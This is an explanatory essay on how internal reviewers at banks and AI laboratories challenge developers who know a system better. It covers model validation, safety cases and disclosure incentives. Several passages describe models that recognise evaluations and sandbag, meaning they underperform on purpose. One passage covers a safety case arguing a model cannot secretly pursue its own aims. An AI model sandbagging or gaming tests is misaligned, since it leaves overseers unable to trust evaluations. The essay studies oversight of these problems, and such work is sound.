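# How internal reviewers challenge AI systems they understand less well than the developers do

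## What internal reviewers do and what they know less about

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often have internal reviewers, employees who test, question or audit what the developers say about a system, both before and after its release. Reviewers at a bank check the model that scores loan applicants, while those at an AI laboratory check the evidence that a new language model will not help someone make a weapon. The developers built the system and nearly always know it better than the reviewers do. This difference, whether in skill or in information, is the expertise gap. It matters because a reviewer who has to take the developers' word for most of the facts may end up approving whatever the developers already believe.

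### The reviewers

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, describes one version of the job in some detail. A model validator at a bank receives a model's design, data and assumptions, along with the results of the developers' own tests. The validator judges whether the design is sound, compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and reports errors, limits on proper use and corrections to make. The regulators want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about change, but they set no enforceable standard, so each bank decides what a validator can block. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so a validator assessing a chatbot must rely on the bank's general risk practices. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's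 *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), retired the much-cited earlier guidance, SR 11-7.

Risk and compliance staff work more broadly. They receive the business's own assessments of its risks and produce policies, advice and objections, though management normally has to approve a policy before it takes effect. Internal auditors receive records of how everyone else did their work and report to the board. In a bank, they check whether the validation was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy, but they generally do not repeat the validators' work.

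AI laboratories have set up their own review bodies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities and, where a model may be dangerous, a Safeguards Report on the protections against them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can find that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, can do so without the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

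Anthropic's arrangement is looser. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic specialists draft a risk report, a written assessment of the dangers the company's models pose, and other staff send in criticism of the report's methods and gaps. The critics cannot hold a model back, because the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy requires both officials to pass the criticism on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

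Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which tries to show by experiment how the company's own methods for making and testing safe models could fail. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024), by the team's leader, links that work to a duty of internal review in the company's policy at the time. The team produces demonstrations that other people must then act on. A red team, a group that a company asks to make a system fail or misbehave before others do, works in much the same way. It receives access to the system and reports the attacks that worked. Anthropic describes its Frontier Red Team as stress-testing systems to learn the full extent of their abilities. The company also wants its internal red-teamers to become better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which suggests that insiders do not always have the advantage.

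### The three lines model

Many large companies divide these duties according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the current version in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The business is the first line, which owns its risks and runs the controls on them. Specialists in the second line advise, monitor and challenge the business. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and answers to the board. In a training video, the IIA compares the arrangement to building a house, where crews do the work, a safety officer walks the site, and the owner hires an inspector whose report is credible because the contractor cannot edit it.

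*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could adopt the three-lines model. Suppose such a company is about to release a new language model. The research lead who built it belongs to the first line. Their team lists the ways the model could do harm, estimates how likely and how bad each would be, may retrain the model on selected data to make it behave better, and reports the remaining risk upwards. Risk managers and lawyers in the second line ask whether the list is complete, whether the release is legal and whether the safeguards work. Their head, the chief risk officer, can take a disagreement to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Internal audit, the third line, then examines whether the first two lines did their jobs, and may bring in a red team to see what they missed. It reports to the audit committee of the board,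 which is the only body in this chain that can replace the chief executive. The committee's members are mostly part-time and otherwise depend on the executives for information.

Nobody really knows how well this works. Schuett found no good study showing that the three lines model reduces risk, and in 2022 saw no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it. Two of the criticisms Schuett collects concern the expertise gap: second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and they may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

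Schuett on balance advises against filling the second line with the laboratory's own safety researchers. They have the skill, but Schuett notes that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the 2026 definition of the second line takes in almost everyone, since an information-security department, for example, both builds controls and challenges other people's. A safety team that designs a model's safeguards and then advises on whether they suffice has the same overlap. Moving developers into audit also has a drawback. The IIA treats a gap of at least 12 months as typically enough before people give assurance on a process they used to run, and by then a laboratory may well have replaced the model they knew.

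### Four sources of the gap

Reviewers can know less than developers for four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

When people say internal reviewers know less than developers, they usually mean technical skill. A reviewer may not know how developers train a large model, what a sensible test looks like, or which prompts get the best work from the model. Hiring and training can narrow this gap, though Schuett expected AI companies to have trouble finding people who know both AI and risk management. In most cases, they would have to hire an expert in one and teach them the other.

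A reviewer with every relevant skill may still lack private information, such as what data the developers used, how many tests they ran before the one they reported, or which results they left out. Banks face an extreme case when they buy a model, because the vendor may not hand over the code, data or method, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges. Inside a laboratory, the barrier is more often confidentiality. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with all its regular-clearance staff. That is fairly generous, but readers still see only what the drafters included.

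Reviewers also run short of time. US bank regulators accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before the validators have finished, if it takes more care over the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. OpenAI, which now releases models more often, runs automated evaluations on every major release and keeps slower expert studies for cases that need more evidence. Developers run short of time too. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended, because its teams were still improving their methods. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

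The remaining source is model behaviour that nobody understands, including the developers. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Developers cannot disclose an understanding they do not have, but when they are partly guessing, their lead over the reviewer is smaller than their job titles suggest.

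Developers may know how a model works but have little idea what harm it could do. OpenAI has domain experts write its biological evaluations, and its advisory group can seek opinions from specialists who "may not necessarily be AI experts". A biologist may see that a vague answer would be enough for someone with some laboratory experience, or that a fluent answer leaves out the step where novices fail. In a bank, a credit officer who sees a model reject reliable customers has evidence that the developers lack, and the regulators see value in having business managers question a model's methods when its results surprise them. Schuett makes a similar point about lawyers and ethicists in the second line. These people could not rerun the tests, but they may well be the best judges of whether the tests measured the right thing.

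### An example: the model that failed a dangerous-capability test

Suppose the developers of a new language model report that they tested whether it could give real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, which is roughly the level of capability at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards. The test consists of several hundred written questions about laboratory work. The company decided beforehand that a score of 70% would signal danger. The model scored 52%, and the developers propose to release it without special protections.

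The score shows what the model did on one occasion, but the reviewers need to know what it could do for a determined user. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Leaving luck aside, the best possible elicitation would have produced a score at least as high as the reported one, and the developers' conclusion holds only if that score would still be below 70. The reviewers therefore have to decide whether better elicitation could have added 18 points, which they cannot determine from the score alone.

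Reviewers would first want to know how hard the developers tried to bring out the model's capabilities. Released models usually refuse dangerous questions, so a test may measure refusal and miss what the model knows. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and still treats the result as a lower bound. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, or best-of-N sampling, in which the best of N attempts counts. A model that succeeds in one try out of five will succeed at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and this is the figure that matters to a user who can tell a good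 answer from a bad one. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. To dispute that, a reviewer would need to know which techniques the testers had skipped and roughly how much each one adds.

Reviewers can also question the choice of test. Written questions are a proxy for laboratory work, and a study of novices doing that work in a lab would be a closer test but take far longer. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish it. A low score helps to rule it out only if any dangerous model would have to answer these questions correctly, and the biologist is likely to be a better judge of that than the developers.

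Reviewers must also find out which version of the model was tested. Developers save many versions during training, and they may release a different one from the one they tested. This is the easiest of the reviewers' doubts to settle, because they can ask for the log, and a decent log records which version was tested. OpenAI calls for a fresh assessment when a change in deployment makes the old report inapplicable, for instance when customers can now train the model further. But a version that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or compresses from a cleared model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. The developers will usually be the first to judge whether there is such a reason.

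Reviewers cannot establish from logs whether a model noticed that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in tests than in use. If it performs worse than it could, they call this sandbagging. In OpenAI's 2026 risk tiers for loss of control, the lowest tier already includes models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. The middle tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong safety argument about a technology that may increasingly detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI plans to find a form of elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Both responses require someone to suspect sandbagging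 first.

Reviewers who cannot resolve these doubts can still ask what the company should do in the meantime. OpenAI reports that, even without direct evidence, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that rule, a reviewer only has to notice that the developers cannot show the true figure is below 70%, which takes much less knowledge than proving that 52% is too low. But the company's leadership decides whether the rule applies in a given case.

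People disagree about what would make internal reviewers' challenges effective, and five views stand out. Some say reviewers must match the developers' expertise, because a person who could not have run a test will not notice when someone else has run it badly. Others say developers should have to make a case, with evidence, that reviewers can check step by step. A third group wants reviewers to audit the organisation and leave the model to others, looking at who ran the test, under what rules and with what incentives. Researchers who study weak overseers argue that weaker reviewers can judge stronger experts if the procedure is good, such as having two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less. Still others think reviewers lack authority more than knowledge, because they often know enough to object but nobody has to listen.

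## The view that reviewers must match the developers' expertise

The most direct way to close the expertise gap is to choose reviewers who could have built the system themselves. People who take this view can point to banks, where US regulators have asked for expert checks on models since at least 2000.

Their case rests largely on choices that developers make but don't write down. The Federal Reserve and a fellow regulator observed in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, that developers' experience and judgment influence a model's inputs and components as much as their technical knowledge does. A developer who fills in missing incomes with the average has chosen that method over several others, which the documentation may not mention. A reviewer has to know that another method exists to ask what would have happened under it. Similarly, someone who had spent months drawing out models' abilities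 would notice that nobody had tried best-of-N sampling on the language model that scored 52% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A less experienced reviewer could read the same report carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

Skill matters again after the reviewer objects. The developers will almost certainly have an answer, and a reviewer who cannot tell whether it is technically sound must either accept it or keep objecting for reasons nobody else will take seriously.

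### Effective challenge from 2000 to 2026

In May 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Risk Modeling*, a bulletin to bank chief executives and examiners about the danger of relying on financial models that nobody had properly tested. The OCC wrote that validation takes "considerable subjective business judgement as well as technical expertise". It involved independently reviewing the model's logic, comparing the model with others, and checking its predictions against later events. But the OCC (2000) required validators to be independent of the model's builders only "when feasible", presumably because a small bank might have just one or two people who could do either job.

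SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, made effective challenge a guiding principle and tied it to reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers had better incentives if they worked separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture supported criticism. Competence meant technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence came from explicit authority, stature within the bank and the backing of senior managers.

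The two regulators also explained why a bank could not leave criticism of a model to its users. Users tend to object to a model only when it hurts their results. They also concentrate on the parts that affect their own performance or pay, and may decide that a model is safe simply because its results look good for the bank. Someone else has to review the rest of the model, and has to understand it without the users' daily experience.

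SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, restates the three conditions in similar wording as expertise, independence and standing. But according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, the regulators dropped their detailed treatment of separate reporting lines, reviewers' pay and explicit authority to challenge developers.

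In its place, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies wrote that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. They added that technical knowledge and modelling expertise make meaningful criticism possible. This is about as close as a regulator has come to endorsing the view that expertise matters most. A bank could now have a strong validator work alongside the developers and still describe the validation as sound, although the agencies mention conflicting incentives between the two groups as something to manage.

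The agencies also promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act against breaches of the law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a similar shift in general supervision away from process and documentation and towards material financial risks.

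It is unclear how much difference this makes. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, predicts that examiners will keep asking banks what their effective challenge consists of. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though the regulators had called it guidance. Still, a bank now has less to fear from saving money on expert validators, at least until one of its models fails badly.

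### The steps of a validation

When a bank's developers build a model to predict which borrowers will default, the validator starts with its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the data, design and assumptions suit the purpose. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of experience with model risk, lists many checks that any careful analyst could do. The validator looks for missing incomes, negative credit scores and dates in mixed formats. Other checks need knowledge of the business. An enormous income might be a typing error or belong to a rich customer, and a credit officer is as likely as a modeller to know which.

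The harder part of assessing conceptual soundness does require the developers' level of skill. Developers may use a neural network to compress hundreds of facts about a customer's purchases into a few hidden variables. The validator must then judge whether the compression discarded anything that matters for predicting default. The validator can't look up the answer, and would hardly know where to start without having built such a network. Under SR 26-2, when it is impractical to check the theory behind a model, the agencies accept interpretability measures, which estimate how the model uses its inputs, or benchmarking against other models. These alternatives make the step easier to complete, but the validator still needs to know when an interpretability measure is misleading.

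Replication requires less expertise from the reviewer, who reruns the developers' code on the same data, or rebuilds the model from its documentation, and checks that the numbers match. This takes competent programming and full access, but not much insight into why the model works. Replication can catch slips such as the spreadsheet errors in the JPMorgan risk model that failed in 2012, but it cannot catch a bad idea, because a faithful copy of the model will produce the same numbers as the original.

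For the benchmark, the validator builds or borrows a comparison model, often a simpler one. If a plain statistical model with ten variables ranks borrowers almost as well as the developers' neural network, the developers have to justify the extra complexity. If the two models disagree sharply about certain borrowers, the validator can investigate those cases. The validator has to be able to build models, though perhaps not as well as the developers can. However, an unskilled validator will build a poor comparison model, which will make the developers' model look better than it is.

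Comparing the model's outputs with outcomes takes less expertise. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 200 defaults, but 260 occurred. If the defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, and the result would be more than four standard deviations too high. Anyone with basic statistics can work this out. Explaining the excess is harder, because a recession makes many people default at once, so the cause may be the economy rather than the model. But the validator doesn't need to know the explanation to insist that the developers find one. The agencies consider such comparisons particularly helpful when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment.

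Monitoring means repeating the comparison after the bank starts using the model, and watching for changes in customers, products or markets. Someone with modelling skill should decide how large a change is cause for concern. After that the work is mostly routine, and staff with much less training can do it.

So reviewers need the developers' level of skill only for the harder half of conceptual soundness, though it is also very useful for the benchmark. The other steps mainly require access, patience and some statistics.

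### Generative AI and models from vendors

Banks have disagreed about whether to validate generative AI tools. When they gave their staff Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's language models, most classified it as a productivity tool and so did not validate it. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, reports that most people in the industry agreed with this decision because validation would have delayed them. One bank's head of AI told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a large general model on which other companies build products. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, however, were validating such tools by default before the regulators withdrew SR 11-7.

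Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative system and every application built on it as models and validate them before use. Sharma accepts that this validation cannot be as thorough as for a conventional model. Banks would also need a library of approved prompts and, above all, people to check the outputs for hallucinations, which are plausible but made-up statements. Sharma bases the advice on tests but has kept the results confidential, so it is hard to know how many problems the validation found.

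A bank's validators cannot really assess the design of a foundation model, because the vendor holds most of the information and even its own developers understand the model only partly. But the validators can assess how the bank uses the model. Suppose staff use Copilot to summarise loan files, and the validators check 100 summaries without finding a serious error. If 3% of summaries had serious errors, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the validators can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. This holds only if the 100 files resemble the ones staff will use and a checker would notice the errors. The validators therefore need to know about statistics and loans much more than about how to train a language model.

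SR 26-2 does not cover these tools or agentic AI, which can also take actions, so regulators have left the matter largely to the banks. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC (2026) said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

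In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the harm it could do and how much it can do on its own, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with higher stakes may deserve more independent validation, but the OCC imposes no requirements, so a bank can still decide that nobody with modelling skill needs to review its chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the established principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with the degree of independence adapted to the use.

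Vendor models weaken the case for requiring reviewers to match the developers' expertise, even when the models are conventional. An expert validator who cannot see the code has little advantage over an ordinary one, and both have to rely on outcomes and monitoring. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and should document and justify any changes it makes for its own use. In 2011 the regulators accepted that a smaller bank might not need its own technical developers, provided it chose models and variables that suited its business. Federal agencies have proposed new guidance on outside suppliers and were still collecting comments in November 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

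### Reviewers who could build the model

AI laboratories apply the same idea when they ask researchers who could build models to review them, as Anthropic does with its Alignment Stress-Testing team. Most of the bank's steps have a counterpart in AI review. For the model that scored 52%, when 70% would have signalled danger, the conceptual question is whether written answers show that a model could help in a real laboratory. To replicate the result, reviewers rerun the test on the version named in the log. Instead of building a rival benchmark, they make a second attempt at elicitation with their own prompts, their own tools and more sampled answers, preferably before they see how the developers did it.

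If the reviewers reach 71% on the same questions, and the gain is not just luck, they have shown that the developers' conclusion was wrong. If they reach 58%, the conclusion stands, but the developers' own effort missed at least six points. A more skilful team might find more, so how reassuring the result is depends on the reviewers' skill, as it does with a bank's benchmark.

Comparison with outcomes works less well in AI laboratories than in banks. A bank sees defaults every month, whereas a laboratory hopes its model never helps someone make a weapon, and might not find out if it did. Laboratories therefore lack much of the evidence that a less skilled reviewer could have used, and must depend on conceptual soundness and rival elicitation, where skill matters most. This is a better argument for expert reviewers in laboratories than anything in the banks' own experience.

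### Objections and replies

One obvious objection is that too few people have the developers' expertise. After the 2000 bulletin, a speaker from the OCC described validating models far simpler than today's as "critically dependent on expertise, and costly". A laboratory that employs someone who can build a leading model will usually want them to build one. Schuett also has doubts about finding people who know both AI and risk management, as a reviewer who could match the developers ideally would.

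Supporters can reply that a company should ration its experts. Under SR 26-2, a bank may do little more than list its unimportant models and monitor their performance. Sudjianto and Zhang also vary the depth of validation with the risk, and would have developers do some of the early validation as long as independent people review it critically. A laboratory could keep its best reviewers for elicitation and the choice of tests, and let others check the logs. This is reasonable, but someone must decide which systems are unimportant before an expert has looked at them, and that person may well be a developer.

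Pay is another problem. Anyone who could build the system could also take a developer's job, so a company that pays reviewers less will tend to lose the good ones, and developers may regard the rest as people who could not get a better job. But if the company matches the developers' pay and part of it comes as shares, or as a bonus that depends on releases, the reviewers earn more when they approve things. A company can pay equal salaries, keep releases out of the bonus formula and promote people for finding faults. Shares are harder to deal with, because their value may depend on the next release whatever the contract says. Some skilled people will also leave because they would rather build things than criticise them, and more money may not change their minds.

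Reviewers who stay may still end up doing development work. A reviewer who finds a fault in the elicitation is often the best person to repair it, and developers who are short of time will welcome the help. The next review then partly covers the reviewer's own work. In 2000, the OCC addressed this problem by letting developers change a model's software only after an independent person had reviewed and approved the change. A laboratory could follow the same principle by giving the repaired test to a different expert, or by moving people between building and reviewing with a gap in between, as the IIA advises for auditors. Both remedies need more experts, who are already scarce. Some movement between the roles is useful, though, because people who have recently built a model know where its developers were likely to cut corners.

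Shared blind spots are the more serious difficulty, because better recruitment can make them worse. Suppose the developers miss one serious flaw in five. If an equally skilled reviewer also misses one in five, and their mistakes are unrelated to the developers', only one flaw in 25 gets past both. But reviewers who trained in the same places and read the same papers may miss the same flaws as the developers, in which case one in five still gets through. With a weaker reviewer who misses half of all flaws, but for unrelated reasons, only one in ten would get past both.

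These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know how much the mistakes of developers and expert reviewers overlap. The years before the 2008 financial crisis suggest that the overlap can be large. According to American Banker, financial institutions relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in extreme conditions. The people who built the models were skilled, yet the same kind of error turned up at many firms. The article attributes this to a lack of independent challenge and governance, which would be a reason to have more expert reviewers. But experts who shared the assumption about losses would probably have approved the models.

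Supporters of the view could reply that reviewers can match the developers' skill and still approach the system differently. A laboratory might hire reviewers from a rival that uses other methods, or have them design their own test before they read the developers' version. It could also pair them with the biologist who knows where novices fail. These precautions are sensible, but anyone who recommends them accepts that a reviewer's value depends partly on knowing things the developers do not, and a biologist can supply some of that knowledge without being able to build the model.

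## The view that developers must make a case reviewers can check

A biologist who could not build a language model may still be able to follow a written argument about one. Developers can provide this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developers, who know the system best, then do most of the work of showing that it is safe, and reviewers only have to judge whether they have succeeded.

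The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Aircraft and car makers use them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as that releasing a model without special protections poses no unacceptable risk. The developers divide it into smaller claims, argue that these together establish the top-level claim, and support each of the smallest with evidence such as a test result. A defeater is a doubt that would break a step in this argument. Some defeaters rebut a claim by showing that it is false. Others undercut it by showing that the evidence doesn't support it, though it may still be true. For example, evidence that a model was sandbagging on a test would undercut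 a claim based on its low score.

The best-known AI safety cases make an inability argument, claiming that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from two arguments about systems that could cause harm. A control argument claims that safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument claims that people can trust the system not to cause it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developers list the ways an attacker might use the model, choose test tasks that stand in for them, decide how to run the tests, and connect the results to the claim.

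The language model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test would need a similar argument, in which the developers would have to defend at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Can a non-specialist test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 52%, and the company had set the danger level at 70% beforehand | Test log and a dated record of the decision | Runs missing from the report, or a danger level chosen afterwards | Yes, with access to the records |
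| The company will release the version it tested | Version log | Further training after the test | Yes, though an expert must judge whether a change matters |
| Any model that could help a novice would score at least 70% | Comparison with novices' work in a laboratory | A model that does badly on paper but helps in practice | A biologist can |
| Better elicitation would not have added 18 points | List of techniques tried and the gain from each | A technique nobody tried | Only partly, because the list does not show what is missing |
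| The model did not underperform on purpose | Its written reasoning during the test | Signs that it recognised the test | No |

A careful reader without technical training can also check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. If all five claims are true, the model cannot give a novice real help with a known weapon, but it might still help an experienced biologist, or help someone make a new weapon.

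Some links in the argument depend more on knowledge of the company than of the model. In the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues examined, one claim was that the company would take the system offline within a day if it stopped being safe. A finance director who knows what a day offline costs may be better able than the developers to judge whether the company would do so.

A long argument also gives reviewers many claims to challenge. If each of the five claims in the table independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for a seven-part fragment of the cyber case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. The exact figures deserve little trust, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*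 found little evidence that any method for calculating such confidence works reliably in practice. But less expert reviewers still benefit, because they need to find only one weak claim to show that the developers have not yet made their case.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Six outside reviewers tried this on a real case and described it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind claimed that a model would need two abilities to do so: basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on, and the stealth of a top human. It reported that the model did poorly on tests of both.

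The reviewers found several faults that someone could confirm without knowing how to train a model. Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. DeepMind also claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. DeepMind did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" covered only its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

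The reviewers offered two counterexamples to the claim about human oversight. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in August 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of runaway orders. Neither company's staff needed stealth to cause this damage. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

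Checking other links took more expertise. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. They considered the results moderately good evidence that the model could not match the best humans at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. A non-specialist could have noticed that DeepMind offered no argument on this point, but could not have judged such an argument.

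It is unclear how far this supports the view that non-specialists can check a safety case, because all six reviewers had strong scientific and technical backgrounds. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety work also spotted more problems on first reading. A non-specialist could have counted the situational-awareness tests, but might not have thought to ask whether they really differed from one another.

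The review took about four person-months, partly because the team had little contact with DeepMind and had to work out for itself what the system was and how it might cause harm. The team thought it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information if it had had closer contact. It also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, which internal reviewers could have found out by asking.

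### What reviewers should make of silence

Developers choose which evidence to give reviewers to check. Economists have studied this as a disclosure problem, usually using the example of a company that knows its own prospects and investors who do not.

Suppose developers score how often a model's safeguards block dangerous requests, from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. They can withhold the score but cannot falsify it. If reviewers know the score exists, they might at first assume that a hidden one is average, or 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then reveal them. The scores still hidden would average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would reveal theirs too, and so on down to zero. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts this result, which the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Reviewers who know what evidence exists and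 assume the worst about whatever is missing end up seeing all of it, even if they have no particular skill in running the test.

The argument fails if reviewers cannot tell whether developers ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studied managers' reluctance to release information such as earnings forecasts, and showed that managers with bad news can pretend to have no news. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers did not run the test and so have nothing to show, though their models would have scored 50 on average. Of the 100 who did run it, the 41 with scores below 41 stay silent, and their average is about 20.5. The average for all 141 silent developers is then (100 × 50 + 41 × 20.5) / 141, or about 41. A developer who scored 35 does better by staying silent, and one who scored 45 does better by disclosing, so no developer gains by switching.

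Developers hide any score below 100√(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), where q is the chance that they ran the test. This cut-off falls from 41 when q is 50% to 24 when q is 90%, and to 9 when q is 99%.

This formalizes part of the expertise gap. The reviewers' estimate depends on what they believe q to be, and they need some experience to know which tests a competent laboratory would almost certainly run. Suppose the developers always run the test, but inexperienced reviewers think they run it half the time. The developers can then hide every score below 41, and the reviewers will treat the hidden scores as 41 when they average about 20. An expert who knew that everyone runs the test would assume the worst about any missing score, so the developers would disclose their scores.

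Reviewers can also find out directly whether the developers ran the test. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye showed that companies hide less as investors become more likely to know whether there is anything to hide. In the example with q at 50%, if the reviewers also have an even chance of finding out, the cut-off falls from 41 to about 28. Internal reviewers should have a better chance than outsiders because they can look at computing logs or ask a colleague.

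On a test of dangerous knowledge, developers would want to hide high scores rather than low ones. Reviewers who see a score of 52% therefore have to consider whether another run scored 71%.

### Required tests and assurance checklists

A company can bring q close to 100% by requiring certain tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes testing a model's dangerous abilities before safeguards are added, its refusals afterwards, and how easily someone can get around the safeguards. This would expose developers who report results only for the version with safeguards, a practice that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns about. With a required list, a reviewer who has never run such a test can see that a result is missing. Experts still have to write and update the list, but a few can do so for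 many reviewers.

The company must also penalize developers for withholding evidence. Under the rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a system gets the lowest overall rating if the assessors lack adequate access to any stage of its development, and the next lowest if they have access but find that a stage falls short of basic industry standards. Developers with poor evidence therefore do better by showing it, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument relies on that incentive.

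It matters whether the developers or the reviewers choose the tests. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, studied a sender who chooses what evidence to gather, and found that the receiver always does better when it cannot watch the sender gather it. This is probably because a sender who knows it is being watched can commit to a test that suits it. If the reviewers choose the tests, the developers lose that advantage.

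An assurance checklist covers evidence that no list of tests could anticipate. Developers must state, for example, that they know of no result that contradicts the ones they reported. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced such a checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

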